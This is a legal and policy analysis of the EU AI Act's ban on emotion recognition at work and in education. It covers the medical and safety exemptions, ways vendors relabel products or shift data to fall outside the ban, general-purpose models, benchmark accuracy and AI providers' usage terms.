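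Vehicle law also requires both systems to keep their data internal, delete them immediately after processing and never make them available to third parties. The natural reading of "third parties" includes the driver's employer. But these limits apply to the compulsory systems and would probably not cover an extra camera that the firm buys to receive reports on its drivers.

The camera's vendor is the first to decide its purpose, through its sales material and instructions. A vendor that advertises mood reports on drivers to haulage firms is already placing a banned system on the market, unless a safety reason covers the reports. The firm then decides how it uses the camera. Drivers and their representatives should at least be consulted, but they do not decide the purpose.

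Each new use of a system needs its own medical or safety reason, because Article 5 bans use separately from putting a system into service. A firm might argue that its lawful reason for installing the system also covers later uses, since the exemption depends on intent, but this argument should fail.

The most direct evidence that the purpose has changed is the software's output. *StreamingClaw Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that analyses live video, in which a short written description defines the driver monitoring function. The description lists what the software should look for and requires one result, a fatigue level from 0 to 2. If the firm added a field for irritation, an inspector could see the change in the description.

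However, an inspector would have to check what triggers each score as well as what the developer called it. In that description, closed eyes trigger level 2 of the "fatigue" score and a yawn triggers level 1, but looking down at a phone, which is distraction rather than tiredness, triggers level 0 of the same score.

How the firm handles the data is equally good evidence of its purpose. A drowsiness alert is useful for a few minutes, so a firm that stores alerts for a year under each driver's name probably has another purpose. If a driver's high stress reading never leads to a break or a change of route but appears in his annual review, the safety reason is hard to believe.

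**Which rules then apply.** The answer changes with each use of the same camera:

| Use of the camera | Under the EU ban | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Warns a tired driver in the cab | Outside, because fatigue is a physical state | GDPR |
| Sends fatigue alerts to managers for appraisals | Still outside | GDPR; probably high-risk under the Act's employment entry |
| Warns a driver that he seems angry, to prevent a crash | Inside the definition; lawful only if the safety exemption applies | GDPR; disclosure; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
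| Sends anger scores to managers for bonuses | Forbidden | GDPR |

The second row shows a gap in the Commission's rule against reusing data, which covers only systems that need the exemption. Fatigue detection systems do not need it, so the rule does not protect a driver who loses his bonus because of his fatigue data. He has to rely on employment law and the GDPR, which also limits the reuse of personal data for new purposes.

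In the third row, the firm would have to show that scoring anger prevents crashes that the compulsory warnings, speed limits and rest breaks do not. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* confirm that the system would still be high-risk even if the firm showed this. The Act exempts some high-risk systems that perform only minor tasks, but not those that profile people. Profiling includes evaluating people's behaviour or performance at work, so an anger score for a named driver would almost certainly count.

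The draft is also unclear about attention. It describes a lawful system that detects when a driver "loses focus", but explains this as drowsiness, falling asleep or sudden health problems, which are all physical. A lorry driver who is bored but wide awake is in none of these states. A system that inferred his boredom would probably need the safety exemption, and a moving lorry is a good example of the "specific danger" the Commission has in mind.

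### Should the exemptions exist?

The case for the medical exemption is strongest for people who would use the technology themselves. Without the exemption, an employer who gave an autistic engineer software to interpret colleagues' expressions would break the law. Clinicians also have reason to want the exemption, because hospital staff can be patients too. The Commission accepts that emotion recognition has benefits in diagnosis, treatment and safety.

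Developers and employers make a broader argument about prevention. Some respondents to the Dutch consultation saw potential benefits in monitoring stress, according to BABL AI's *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban*. EU law also obliges employers to protect their workers' health, and Wolters Kluwer suggests that monitoring technology could help them do so. Its example is a headband, studied by the EU's workplace safety agency, that reads brain waves to detect fatigue and moments of sleep and immediately alerts the wearer. But detecting fatigue does not need the exemption, and the same is true of the drowsy driver example in the industry's 2023 campaign.

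EPIC asked the Dutch authority to apply the ban without exceptions. It argued that emotion recognition rests on poor science and is unnecessary for safety, since limits on driving time, mandatory breaks and sensors that detect swerving already deal with tired drivers. The EU's steering-based warnings support this point. EPIC also objected that security systems which claim to detect guilt or criminal intent threaten the right not to incriminate oneself. Amnesty International (2025) asked the Dutch authorities for a ban in every context where human rights are at stake, which would reach well beyond workplaces and schools. The Dutch authority has called the technology "dubious and risky", according to MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is ‘risky,’ Dutch privacy regulator warns*.

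A more theoretical objection is that the exemptions contradict the reasons for the ban. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that lawmakers treated emotion recognition as inaccurate, when the real problem is the assumption that outward signs correspond to inner states at all. On this view, the exemptions permit the technology wherever someone can overcome the objection about accuracy.

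Article 5 requires an employer to show that its reason for using the system is safety, but not that the system is accurate. Accuracy is especially important here because if a stress monitor wrongly reports that a panicking crane operator is calm, his supervisor may let him continue when she would otherwise have stopped him. The Commission's necessity test should exclude systems that do not work, since a useless measure can't be necessary, but the Guidelines do not state this directly.

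The two exemptions should therefore be judged separately. The medical exemption has at least one convincing example, in which a worker, not her employer, relies on the inference. The familiar examples for the safety exemption either involve fatigue, which the definition excludes, or have less intrusive alternatives. That leaves a small group of jobs in which a worker's fear or stress could itself cause a disaster that no physical safeguard would prevent.

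The Dutch regulator could not have granted EPIC's main request, because a national authority can't delete an exemption from an EU law. But the Act lets member states adopt rules that are more favourable to workers, and the European Commission gives the example of a national law that forbids emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes. Such a law would also ban the autistic engineer's glasses at work unless it made an exception for them. Unions may be able to negotiate stricter limits in collective agreements, such as allowing aids that a worker requests and forbidding any that the employer imposes. These options exist only for workers, so students have to rely on the exemption as the EU wrote it.

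## How can a product keep its function and fall outside the definition?

A vendor with no medical or safety reason can still try to sell a product that the ban does not describe. Suppose call-centre managers want to know which agents lose patience with callers, and a vendor sells software that scores agents' voices for anger. The vendor could rename the score, or report only how loudly each agent spoke and let the managers draw the conclusion. It could also analyse transcripts instead of voices, or score the callers instead of the agents. Each approach relies on particular words in the AI Act, and some are legally much stronger than others.

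### Renaming the output

Because Article 5(1)(f) refers to "emotions", a vendor may relabel its product as a measure of attitude, tone, engagement or empathy, which sound more like skills or habits than feelings.

The European Commission has warned against using the term "attitude" to get around the ban. This warning is easy to apply to "angry attitude", which names an emotion, but harder to apply to a "professionalism" score that falls whenever an agent sounds angry.

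"Tone" can refer to measurable properties of a voice, such as pitch and volume, or to feelings, as on a scale from "hostile" to "warm". Recital 18 allows software to detect a raised voice, but the Commission treats software that monitors the "emotional tone" of a team's video calls as banned.

Labels such as "engaged" and "interested" are harder to classify. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* describes how the journalist Ellen Cushing used MorphCast, a program that reads emotions from webcam video, during a meeting with her boss. The program labelled her mostly "amused", "determined" and "interested", and occasionally "impatient". Recital 18 includes amusement among its eleven examples of emotions, but not determination or interest. A vendor that kept only those two labels would still risk falling within the definition, because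 the list is not exhaustive and Manokara and colleagues counted both as positive emotions in their study of facial actions.

Vendors have their best argument for falling outside the definition when a product scores "empathy". An empathy score could describe what the agent feels for the caller, which is close to an emotion, or how the agent comes across to the caller, which is a fact about the listener. Hume, a New York voice AI company, describes its software in the second way. In AOL's *Are you 80% angry and 2% sad?*, a 2024 newspaper feature, its chief executive Alan Cowen says that the model predicts which emotions an utterance will evoke, and that the aim is only to understand people's overt expressions.

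A vendor could argue that its score predicts how a typical listener would react and infers nothing about the agent. Article 5 covers the emotions "of a natural person", which the Commission takes to mean a concrete individual, and a typical listener is not one. The argument would be weak if the vendor trained the software on voices that people had labelled "irritated" or "bored", because the software would then be detecting irritation and describing it as an effect on others. A regulator would therefore want to see the training labels as well as the dashboard.

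A vendor could also have its product report a prediction, such as "likely to resign", instead of a feeling. The Commission interprets the ban as covering intentions, so this label would fall outside it only if a court agreed with the Future of Privacy Forum that the ban is narrower.

### Reporting only expressions

A product that reports smiles, frowns or raised voices can fall outside the definition under Recital 18, which excludes the "mere detection" of obvious expressions unless someone uses them to infer emotions. In *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act?*, written before the Commission's Guidelines came out, Santalu found the Act unclear on whether the software itself has to infer the emotions. The Commission repeated the recital's exception in the Guidelines without resolving this.

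Alexandra Prégent, a philosopher at Leiden University, sees the distinction between expressions and emotions as one of several weaknesses in the ban. She criticised the ban's reliance on the technology's unreliability in *Is there not an obvious loophole in the AI act's ban* (2025), a two-page article in *AI & Society*. Her doctoral dissertation, *Emotional privacy* (2026), develops that criticism and sets out the other weaknesses.

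The Act forbids inferring an emotional state but allows software to identify an expression of emotion. Prégent accepts that this makes some sense, since identifying an expression seems less risky than guessing the emotion behind it. But an employer can act on the expression alone. She cites Andrew McStay, director of the Emotional AI Lab at Bangor University, who said in the 2024 feature that a call centre manager could arguably discipline an agent because the software reports that she sounds grumpy, as long as nobody infers that she is grumpy. Prégent concludes that the distinction leaves room for harmful uses and encourages "linguistic gymnastics" from providers who want to avoid the ban or the high-risk tier.

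The Guidelines, which came out after McStay's remark, weaken his example. "Sounds grumpy" is very close to "showing an angry attitude", which the Commission counts as an emotion. To stay outside the definition, a vendor would have to report something plainer, such as "raised her voice nine times". The general point still holds, because a manager can discipline an agent over that number without mentioning her feelings.

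One product can measure both expression and emotion. Prégent describes Mr. Smile, a system that the supermarket chain Aeon introduced in Japan to monitor the "length and sincerity" of employees' smiles. The Act does not apply to Aeon's Japanese shops, but in Europe, measuring the length of a smile would be lawful. Measuring its sincerity would be much harder to defend, since a smile is sincere only if the person feels a matching emotion.

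A product that reports only expressions is also less useful to a manager who wants to know how people feel. The Decoder reports that people in the United States scowl only about 35% of the time when they are angry. A manager who measured anger by counting scowls would miss about two thirds of it, and would also count people who scowl when they concentrate. The ban stops the software from making this unreliable inference, but the manager can still make it.

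Prégent's dissertation makes two further criticisms:

- Providers can escape the high-risk tier by documenting that their system poses no significant risk. This would not help a vendor that scores named workers, because the Act does not allow it for profiling.
- The ban protects people from inaccurate emotion recognition rather than from emotion recognition as such. She credits this point to her 2025 article. If the technology became reliable, the legal protection might weaken, while the threat to privacy would stay the same or grow.

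The second criticism is more important, but it concerns the ban's justification more than its wording. Article 5 does not mention accuracy, so a vendor could not escape the ban by building a more accurate product. But greater accuracy would make it easier to argue for repeal, because lawmakers who had relied on doubts about the science would have to defend the ban on other grounds.

### Replacing voice with text

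The European Commission reads the phrase "on the basis of their biometric data" into the ban from the Act's definition of emotion recognition. If the courts accept that reading, a tool that analyses text instead of voices falls outside the ban. Its vendor can then sell it, without renaming anything, to label an agent "angry" because of what she typed.

Call centres mostly produce speech, which software can turn into text. In *EU AI Act Shock*, an opinion piece for the trade publication UC Today, Scott (2026) argues that call transcripts are plainly lawful because they record words and not feelings. That is right for the transcript alone. It is less clear whether a vendor may run a sentiment program on it, because the Commission's example of lawful text analysis is a program that judges the tone of an article, whereas an agent's transcribed speech started out as her voice.

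A transcript that contains only words probably counts as text. Some transcripts also mark sighs, laughter, long pauses or raised volume, which are characteristics of a person's voice. If the sentiment program uses these marks, a regulator could say that it infers emotions from biometric data. A cautious vendor would remove them before the analysis, but some vendors would be tempted to keep them to get better results.

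How much of the product's function survives depends on how well emotion can be inferred from words. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation*, from November 2026, gives some figures for IEMOCAP, a collection of two-person conversations in which human raters had scored each turn for how pleasant, how activated and how in control the speaker seemed. The researchers used existing language models to convert the words into numbers, sometimes added features from the audio, and trained small models on the result to predict the speaker's next emotional state. One use they had in mind was a customer service agent that anticipates a caller's growing frustration.

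They measured success with a coefficient that is 1 when predictions match the ratings exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated:

| Method | Score for the speaker's next turn |
|---|---|
| Repeat the raters' score for the speaker's previous turn | 0.625 |
| Best program predicting directly from the conversation's content | 0.140 |
| Estimate the previous turn's emotion from its content, then repeat the estimate | 0.071 |

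The first method did well only because it used the human raters' scores, which a call centre would not have. The other two are closer to what a vendor could sell, and both did badly. Even with audio added, the trained programs did not beat the simple rule of repeating the last score.

The researchers had more success predicting whether a speaker's emotion was about to change sharply. Their best version, which included audio, scored 0.305 on a measure where guessing would score 0.237. They could also predict such changes in two of three other dialogue collections.

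These numbers may understate how much text reveals, because the researchers ran small programs on a laptop and forecasting the next emotion is harder than recognising the present one. Larger models may do much better, and Prégent cites evaluations in which GPT-4 improved at recognising emotions from text. The study also did not test personality, although some employers use emotion scores to judge lasting traits such as trustworthiness.

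A test in the 2024 feature suggests that some voice products already rely heavily on words. The journalist scowled and said "I love you" to Hume's demo in as hostile a tone as possible. The software gave the phrase the maximum score of 1 for "love" and 0.642 for "adoration". Cowen replied that the model had probably never encountered the phrase in that tone. One demonstration is weak evidence, but if other voice products behave similarly, a vendor would lose little by switching to transcripts.

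Companies already sell text-based monitoring of staff. Tech Brew reports that Aware, an add-on for the chat platform Slack, checks employees' messages for "sentiment and toxicity". Burger King's headset assistant, Patty, is harder to classify. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that it tracks whether cashiers neglect to say please and thank you. Software that checks for such words would fall outside the EU ban. The Decoder describes Patty as evaluating staff for friendliness, which could mean the same word check or an analysis of their voices. If it analysed voices, it would be in the same position as other tone scores.

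### Scoring the customer

A vendor that scores callers' emotions relies on the words "in the areas of workplace and education institutions". The Commission does not read them as covering customers, although taken literally they might include a customer in a shop, because the shop is a workplace for its staff. Its Guidelines therefore leave call centres free to track their customers' anger.

This route is easy because the customer and the agent are on the same call. Scott describes a typical contact centre in which one voice engine analyses both speakers, and the vendor sells the results as "customer sentiment insights" together with "agent coaching and wellbeing monitoring". In Europe the customer analysis is high-risk and the agent monitoring is banned, so the vendor has to switch off the agent scores. A buyer can't easily check whether the engine has stopped calculating those scores or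 the dashboard just hides them.

The Commission tolerates some accidental screening of employees, such as security staff who appear on a stadium's cameras, if the operator tries to avoid it. A call centre whose phone system records the agent and the caller separately would struggle to justify screening its agents this way, because it could leave the agent's recording out.

Employers can also learn a good deal about staff from customer scores. CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* describes a hypothetical bank customer who calls about an unfamiliar transaction, speaking quickly in a shaky voice. The software flags the customer as "frustrated" and prompts the agent to calm them. If it scores the customer again at the end of the call, the bank can calculate how well each agent calms people and use that in appraisals, without inferring anything about the agent's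 own feelings.

This system would fall outside the ban even though it has some of the same faults as banned systems. An agent could lose a bonus because unreliable software misjudged a customer's voice. The system would be high-risk because it reads customers' emotions, and probably also because it evaluates workers. But until December 2027, the AI Act requires the bank to do little more than tell its customers about it.

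Some employers analyse callers to benefit their staff. Prégent mentions a plan by SoftBank, the Japanese technology company, to alter angry callers' voices so that they sound calmer to the operator. Software like this could protect operators from abuse without producing a score for anyone.

### One call, three products

Suppose a caller starts out furious, and the agent becomes louder and faster until she tells him that she has already explained this twice. He then calms down. The vendor's original product analyses her voice and reports "frustration: 8 out of 10", which the EU ban covers. The vendor considers three replacements:

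| Replacement | Report on this call | EU ban | California's ban, probably from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the agent's voice for "empathy" | "Empathy: 2 out of 10" | Probably inside on the Commission's reading, though the vendor can argue that empathy is a skill | Disputed, since a regulator has to show that the score infers an emotional state |
| Scores a transcript of the agent's words | "Frustration: 7 out of 10" | Outside on the Commission's reading, because the words are not biometric data | Probably inside, because the law does not require biometric data |
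| Scores the caller's voice at the start and end | "Caller's anger fell from 8 to 4" | Outside, because the caller is not a worker | Probably outside, because the software infers nothing about employees' emotions |

The empathy score is the easiest to expose if a regulator can get both versions of the product, because in this example the vendor has only subtracted the old score from 10. The regulator could run the same hundred recordings through both versions and compare the rankings. If the agent who scores highest for frustration always scores lowest for empathy, the vendor has changed only the name. The test would be less conclusive if the vendor had also added measures of skill, such as how often the agent interrupts.

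The same test would not help against the transcript product, even if that product ranked the agents in almost the same order as the original. The transcript product uses different data, and the Commission has said that inference from such data is allowed. The employer would still have to comply with the GDPR, and the product would probably be high-risk because it evaluates workers.

Only the caller product changes what the manager learns. It measures how well the agent handles angry people, which may be more useful than knowing how she feels. On this call, she would score well because the caller calmed down, whereas the original product would have marked her down for her own frustration.

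### What vendors have done since the ban

To prove relabelling, someone would have to show that a vendor changed its description of a product around February 2025 and that the software stayed the same. The label alone isn't enough, because vendors used similar language long before the ban. According to Prégent, HireVue was by 2019 trying to determine whether job candidates were "motivated" and "curious" and had "grit".

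MorphCast's response to the ban is the best documented of any vendor's. While the ban was still in draft, the Italian start-up's founder, Stefano Bargagni, told Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* that the company faced "the threat of extinction". Before the ban applied, MorphCast published *Emotion AI and AI Act Compliance*, which listed questions for judging whether a use is legal, starting with whether it takes place in a prohibited setting. The Decoder reports that MorphCast responded to the ban by moving its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area.

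The move did not put MorphCast's European sales outside the Act, which applies to foreign providers that sell in the EU. The company has since announced that its products are available there again, so it had evidently withdrawn them for a time. It forbids customers to use the products for illegal purposes and makes customers responsible for complying with the Act.

MorphCast has not relabelled its products and still lists "Emotion AI" for Zoom meetings, video conferences and webinars. Its contractual approach may well be lawful, because video calls also happen outside workplaces and schools. But many Zoom meetings are work meetings, and a regulator might reasonably ask what the company does to enforce its terms.

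Other vendors have interpreted the ban in ways that favour their products. iMotions, which sells software for studying human behaviour, argues that in some situations employees "are not being analyzed in their capacity and role as employees". It also tells customers that any use in a workplace needs a thorough risk assessment. The company makes its legal argument openly, but the Commission's broad definition of a workplace makes it uncertain. Retorio is the clearest example of a named company relying on the difference between expressions and emotions. Before the Guidelines came out, EPIC reported Retorio's claim that its coaching product was only "checking facial expressions".

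Scott makes much broader claims, but he doesn't name any vendors or explain how he knows. He writes that a handful have quietly removed sentiment and engagement features from their European products while keeping transcription and summaries. Others, he says, sell "expression detection" and hope regulators accept the distinction from emotion recognition, and many still sell dashboards that show agents' moods. If the first claim is true, those vendors deserve credit for giving up the forbidden function while keeping the harmless ones.

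The evidence that vendors have switched from voice to text is even weaker. Vendors sell text tools, but neither Tech Brew nor The Decoder links them to the European ban, and a company may prefer text because it is cheap to collect.

Patents show even less about evasion. Prégent cites a Snap patent for "Emotion Recognition for Workforce Analytics", which proposes monitoring employees' emotional status regularly to make sure they stay positive. The patent is good evidence that Snap considered the idea, but not that a product exists. Coverage of the patent also appeared in 2024, before the ban applied. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) points out that most patents are never commercialised.

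### How regulators can respond

The Commission's Guidelines call for a broad reading of "emotion" and "workplace", but they limit the ban to inferences from biometric data. Scott is therefore only partly right to expect the "expression detection" argument to fail because the Guidelines tell regulators to interpret the ban broadly. A regulator can use the broad reading of "emotion" against a vendor that renames anger, but a vendor that analyses text can cite the biometric limit.

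The Commission uses a stronger method against evasion elsewhere in the Guidelines. The Act also bans untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. A company might try to avoid this ban by collecting the images in stages, choosing a different group of people each time. The Commission says that this should still count as untargeted scraping if the end result is functionally the same. Applied to emotions, the result of this test would depend on what a score does rather than what it is called, and the comparison of a hundred recordings would measure what it does.

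But the Commission does not apply that approach consistently. It says that the ban on sensitive biometric categories covers software claiming to deduce people's race from their voices, but not software that sorts people by skin colour. Sorting by skin colour could often serve as a rough substitute for sorting by race. A vendor of expression-only software could cite this example to argue that the Commission accepts a measurement even when a forbidden conclusion can easily be drawn from it.

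A product that falls outside Article 5(1)(f) still has to comply with other rules. The European Commission notes that emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools may break the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. It also lists data protection and consumer law, and mentions a directive on platform work that applies from December 2026.

Data protection law is probably the most useful of these against relabelling, because it covers personal data whatever the vendor calls the result. Hungary's order against Budapest Bank did not depend on the voice data being biometric. The GDPR also applies to typed messages, and to callers as well as staff. But it does not ban inferring emotions outright, so the regulator has to examine each employer's purpose, legal basis and safeguards, the kind of case-by-case work that a categorical prohibition was supposed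 to avoid.

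## What happens when a general-purpose model makes the banned inference incidentally?

A vendor has to rename an emotion-reading product, narrow its output or change its data to take it out of the EU ban. The maker of a general-purpose AI system may not need to do any of this. A chatbot that accepts recordings can transcribe a meeting, translate it or list the decisions, and a manager can also ask it who sounded angry. Its maker never sold it as an emotion reader, and the same software produces the transcript and answers the manager's question.

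### A ban on a purpose, and a model without one

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems "to infer emotions", so it identifies a product by its purpose. That works well for older software, because a program that has only learned to sort voices into "angry" and "calm" has an obvious purpose. The survey *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier emotion-recognition programs could handle little beyond the inputs and output formats on which their developers had trained them.

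Large language models work differently. Wu and colleagues describe a model that receives a sample X, such as a recording or a video, together with a question Q. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

next token = the r in V that maximises π(r | Q, X, R)

Here V is the model's vocabulary, R is what it has written so far, and π is the probability it gives to each possible next token. Nothing in the formula is specific to emotions. The purpose comes from Q, which the user writes. Given the same recording, the same model produces a transcript if Q is "Write down what they said" and an emotion label if Q is "Which of them was angry?"

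This makes evasion easier, because the user can do the relabelling. A manager who knows that "angry" is a risky word can ask about "energy" or "attitude" instead, and no vendor has to redesign a dashboard. It also weakens the Act's idea of an intended purpose, because a general-purpose provider can write all its instructions and sales material without mentioning emotions. (General image generators raised a similar problem for the EU's 2026 ban on nudification apps.)

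### What the Guidelines expect of providers and deployers

The European Commission says in three paragraphs of its Guidelines that the bans apply to general-purpose systems as they do to any other AI system, and that each company should take the measures it is best placed to take, given its role and its control over the system.

Deployers must not use any system in a forbidden way, and they must not bypass the provider's safeguards. If a chatbot declines to judge the moods of staff and an employer gets round the refusal by rewording the request, the employer breaks both rules.

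Providers must not release systems that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a forbidden way. The Commission expects them to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against foreseeable misuse, and to exclude forbidden uses in their terms. Its example concerns a different ban, on harmful manipulation. A chatbot's provider should design and test it so that it does not deceive people in ways likely to cause them significant harm. The provider can check for this before release, because the manipulation would happen in the chatbot's own replies.

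Emotion inference is harder to check for, since the same reply can be legal or illegal depending on who asks and why. A film student may ask a chatbot whether an actor sounds sad, but a supervisor may not ask the same about an employee. The Commission therefore expects less of providers where a ban is tied to "a very specific purpose", and it counts the emotion ban as one of these. A provider may not know whether its customer is an employer, or whether a medical or safety reason applies, so it may have to rely mainly on excluding the forbidden use in its terms and giving customers suitable instructions.

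The provider still has to act if it learns that particular customers are misusing the system. It might learn this from a report, or from its own checks if customers use the model through its platform. But its monitoring must not turn into general surveillance of its customers.

This division of duties mostly makes sense, because the employer knows the setting and the provider often does not. But the provider's duty to act depends on what it knows, and its measures "may" include monitoring only where appropriate. A provider that doesn't monitor its platform will learn only of the cases that somebody reports, so it will have fewer to deal with than a provider that does.

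Providers of downloadable models have even less control over how their models are used. Mistral, a French AI company, lets anyone download its audio model Voxtral Small and run it on their own computers. Mistral can write instructions, but it cannot see what an employer who runs the model this way asks it to do. The Act exempts some free and open-source AI from its rules, but the Commission notes that the exemption does not cover systems subject to the Article 5 bans.

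### Capability, and two kinds of incidental inference

Two other passages in the Guidelines support opposite conclusions. The first, the footnote to paragraph 242, suggests that a system can fall under the ban when it goes on the market simply because it is capable of inferring emotions.

There is a reason to look at capability before a sale, because nobody has used the system yet and an authority that wants to stop the sale has to judge the product itself. Taken literally, though, the footnote would make it illegal to sell EU employers almost any assistant that can hear or see, even one whose maker forbids emotion inference. That conflicts with the paragraphs on general-purpose systems, which let a provider rely mainly on its terms and instructions. Those paragraphs deserve more weight, because they discuss the problem directly and use emotion recognition as their example. California's legislators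 faced the same choice in 2026 and replaced "is capable of" with "for".

In the second passage, paragraph 270, the Commission says the ban does not cover the stadium cameras that also scan security staff, because assessing staff is not their "primary objective". A company that sells a general assistant to offices could try the same argument. Its product mainly drafts emails and summarises documents, so any inference about staff would be incidental.

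Two kinds of incidental inference are confused in this argument. The stadium operator uses the system to read emotions, and only the presence of staff is incidental. An office assistant reads emotions as a side function, but everyone whose emotions it reads may be an employee. The stadium operator must also try to avoid screening staff. It escapes the ban only because it can't avoid this completely, whereas a manager who asks an assistant about her team is screening staff on purpose.

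The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers emotion inference as a secondary function, as in a meeting transcription tool that can also infer emotions or exam software that also identifies them. The Commission largely settles the exam case, since it treats eye-tracking software that also detects anxiety as banned, even though the software's main purpose is to catch cheats. A function that somebody uses is therefore not exempt just because it is secondary.

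A function that nobody has used is a harder case. If a vendor sells an office transcription tool with an emotion feature that every customer leaves switched off, the footnote would support a ban on the sale. The vendor could cite the paragraphs on general-purpose systems in its defense, but they would help it less than they help a chatbot company, because it added the feature deliberately and knows it is selling to offices.

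### How well general-purpose models recognise emotions

According to Wu and colleagues, methods based on large language models now compete with specialised emotion software when developers prompt or adapt them suitably. They also handle a wider range of tasks, including reading facial expressions, voices, conversations on video and body signals such as brain activity. However, specialised software sets a fairly low standard, as tests on voices suggest.

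Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *VocalAffectBench*, built a test that a model cannot pass from the words alone. They had speakers perform short scripts that would make sense in several moods, each script in three assigned emotions. A reviewer discarded recordings that did not match the assigned emotion. From the remaining 563 clips, they selected 280, all in English, with 40 for each of seven labels: angry, disgusted, fearful, happy, neutral, sad and surprised. Random guessing would get 14.3% right.

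| Product | All seven labels | Angry clips recognised | Neutral clips recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 44.3% | 57.5% | 75.0% |
| Speech prosody service (Hume) | 38.0% | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus (Alibaba) | 37.9% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Voxtral Small (Mistral) | 34.3% | 17.5% | 47.5% |
| Speech-to-text model (Inworld) | 28.6% | 37.5% | 97.5% |
| gpt-realtime-2 (OpenAI) | 27.9% | 32.5% | 87.5% |

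A general-purpose model from Google recognised emotions better in this test than Hume's service, which is sold specifically for analysing emotion in speech. A ban that covered only products sold for recognising emotions would therefore miss the best performer. Inworld's entry, a speech-to-text model that also returns emotion labels, resembles the Future of Privacy Forum's example of a secondary function.

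The products answered "neutral" 45.3% of the time, although only one clip in seven was neutral. They would often label an angry or frightened colleague as neutral. They did little better on a simpler version of the task, in which Debaupte and colleagues merged the labels into positive, negative and neutral and left out surprise. The best score was 66.2%, slightly below the 66.7% that a program would have scored by always answering "negative", because 160 of the 240 remaining clips were negative.

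False alarms would also be common. Across the six products, the models recognised 38.3% of the angry clips and wrongly labelled about 4% of the others angry. If one remark in twenty at a company's meetings sounded angry and the same error rates held, the software would catch about 19 of the 50 angry remarks in every 1,000. It would also flag about 38 of the other 950, so two out of three flags would be wrong. The actual share of wrong flags could be higher or lower, since people at meetings mostly speak neutrally and real anger is often less obvious than acted anger.

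Humans do much better than models on broader tests. *EmoS* (2026) has ten tasks on perceiving, understanding, using and managing emotions in speech. Human participants averaged 84.8%, GPT-4o-Audio 54.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.6%. Guessing would give 26.4%. Both models are older than the leading ones in VocalAffectBench, and newer models may well score higher.

Managers are likely to ask questions that suit the models better than the questions in these tests. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that models perform better when they can compare emotional states with a reference than when they have to label a single utterance. "Who sounded least happy today?" and "Does Anna sound more stressed than last month?" are both comparisons. The same benchmark found general-purpose models weaker than specialised ones at telling speakers apart, but video-call software usually identifies which microphone a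 voice came from.

A wrong answer is still an inference, so a chatbot's low accuracy does not exempt the manager from the ban. Its errors also affect the people she asks about, because it can state a guess fluently, with a plausible reason and no error rate.

### Assistants that respond to tone

Some voice assistants respond to a user's emotion without reporting it to anyone. In May 2025, Google announced that assistants built on its Gemini models could detect emotion in a user's voice and adapt their replies to it. This is useful to developers because a transcript can leave a speaker's meaning unclear. Debaupte and colleagues give the example of a customer who says "that's fine", which may be a concession, a joke or a sign of frustration. They advise developers to treat emotion labels as one uncertain signal and never to base an action on them alone.

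The EU ban does not apply when the speaker is a customer. It is less clear whether it applies when the speaker is an employee, such as a warehouse worker who asks a voice assistant where to put a pallet. If he sounds exasperated, the assistant might slow down and apologise. No manager receives a score, and the software may go straight from the sound of his voice to a gentler reply without producing the word "exasperated".

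The Commission forbids employers from using digital assistants that measure staff anxiety or boredom, unless a specific danger justifies it. An assistant that only adjusts its tone produces no measurement that anyone can read. But the Commission defines inferring broadly, as deducing information through the system's own analysis, and Google's description of the feature includes detecting emotion. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether the ban covers such an assistant.

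If the ban does cover such an assistant, it is too broad, because a polite reply does the worker little harm. The main danger is that the software might keep a record of the worker's apparent mood. A cautious employer would turn the feature off for staff, or at least make sure that no such record is kept after the conversation ends.

### What the companies' own terms forbid

The Commission lets general-purpose providers rely on their terms, so the wording of those terms matters. Four large providers address emotion inference quite differently in theirs.

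| Company | Settings covered | Data covered | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Workplaces and educational settings | Any | "When necessary for medical or safety reasons" |
| Anthropic | Any | Any | Medical or safety reasons |
| Microsoft | Any | Physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics | None for medical or safety reasons |
| Google | No specific clause | No specific clause | No specific clause |

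OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in a version that took effect on 20 November, follow the EU ban most closely. OpenAI updated them on 29 January 2025, four days before the ban began to apply, to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws, and the current clause covers workplaces and educational settings worldwide. A separate help page, *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*, tells customers in the EU not to use OpenAI's services for any practice that Article 5 forbids.

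OpenAI's clause is broader than the Commission's reading of the law in one respect, because it does not mention biometric data. A manager who pastes her team's emails into ChatGPT and asks who is angry breaks OpenAI's rules but not the ban as the Commission reads it.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to build or support emotion recognition systems or techniques that infer a person's emotions, in any setting. This appears to rule out analysing callers' anger in a call centre, which the EU allows as a high-risk use. But the same section permits analysis that individuals have agreed to, and anonymised or aggregated analysis, as long as nobody uses it for the purposes the section prohibits. Customers must therefore work out whether an employee's agreement makes emotion inference acceptable under the policy, although it would not under EU law.

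Anthropic also requires that when a model evaluates workers, a qualified person reviews its recommendation and the worker knows that AI was involved. If a manager used Claude to assess performance without mentioning emotions, these requirements would apply instead of the outright prohibition.

Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, whose current emotion clause dates from 2025, forbids customers to "attempt to infer" people's emotional states from characteristics such as facial movements or speech patterns. This wording avoids two weaknesses of the EU text. Because the clause covers attempts, customers cannot defend themselves by arguing that the technology does not work. It also lists six emotions and adds other terms "commonly used to describe a person's emotional state", which makes it harder to evade the ban by renaming the emotion. But it has no medical exception, so a company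 that builds glasses to help autistic employees read colleagues' expressions could not use Microsoft's AI services for that function.

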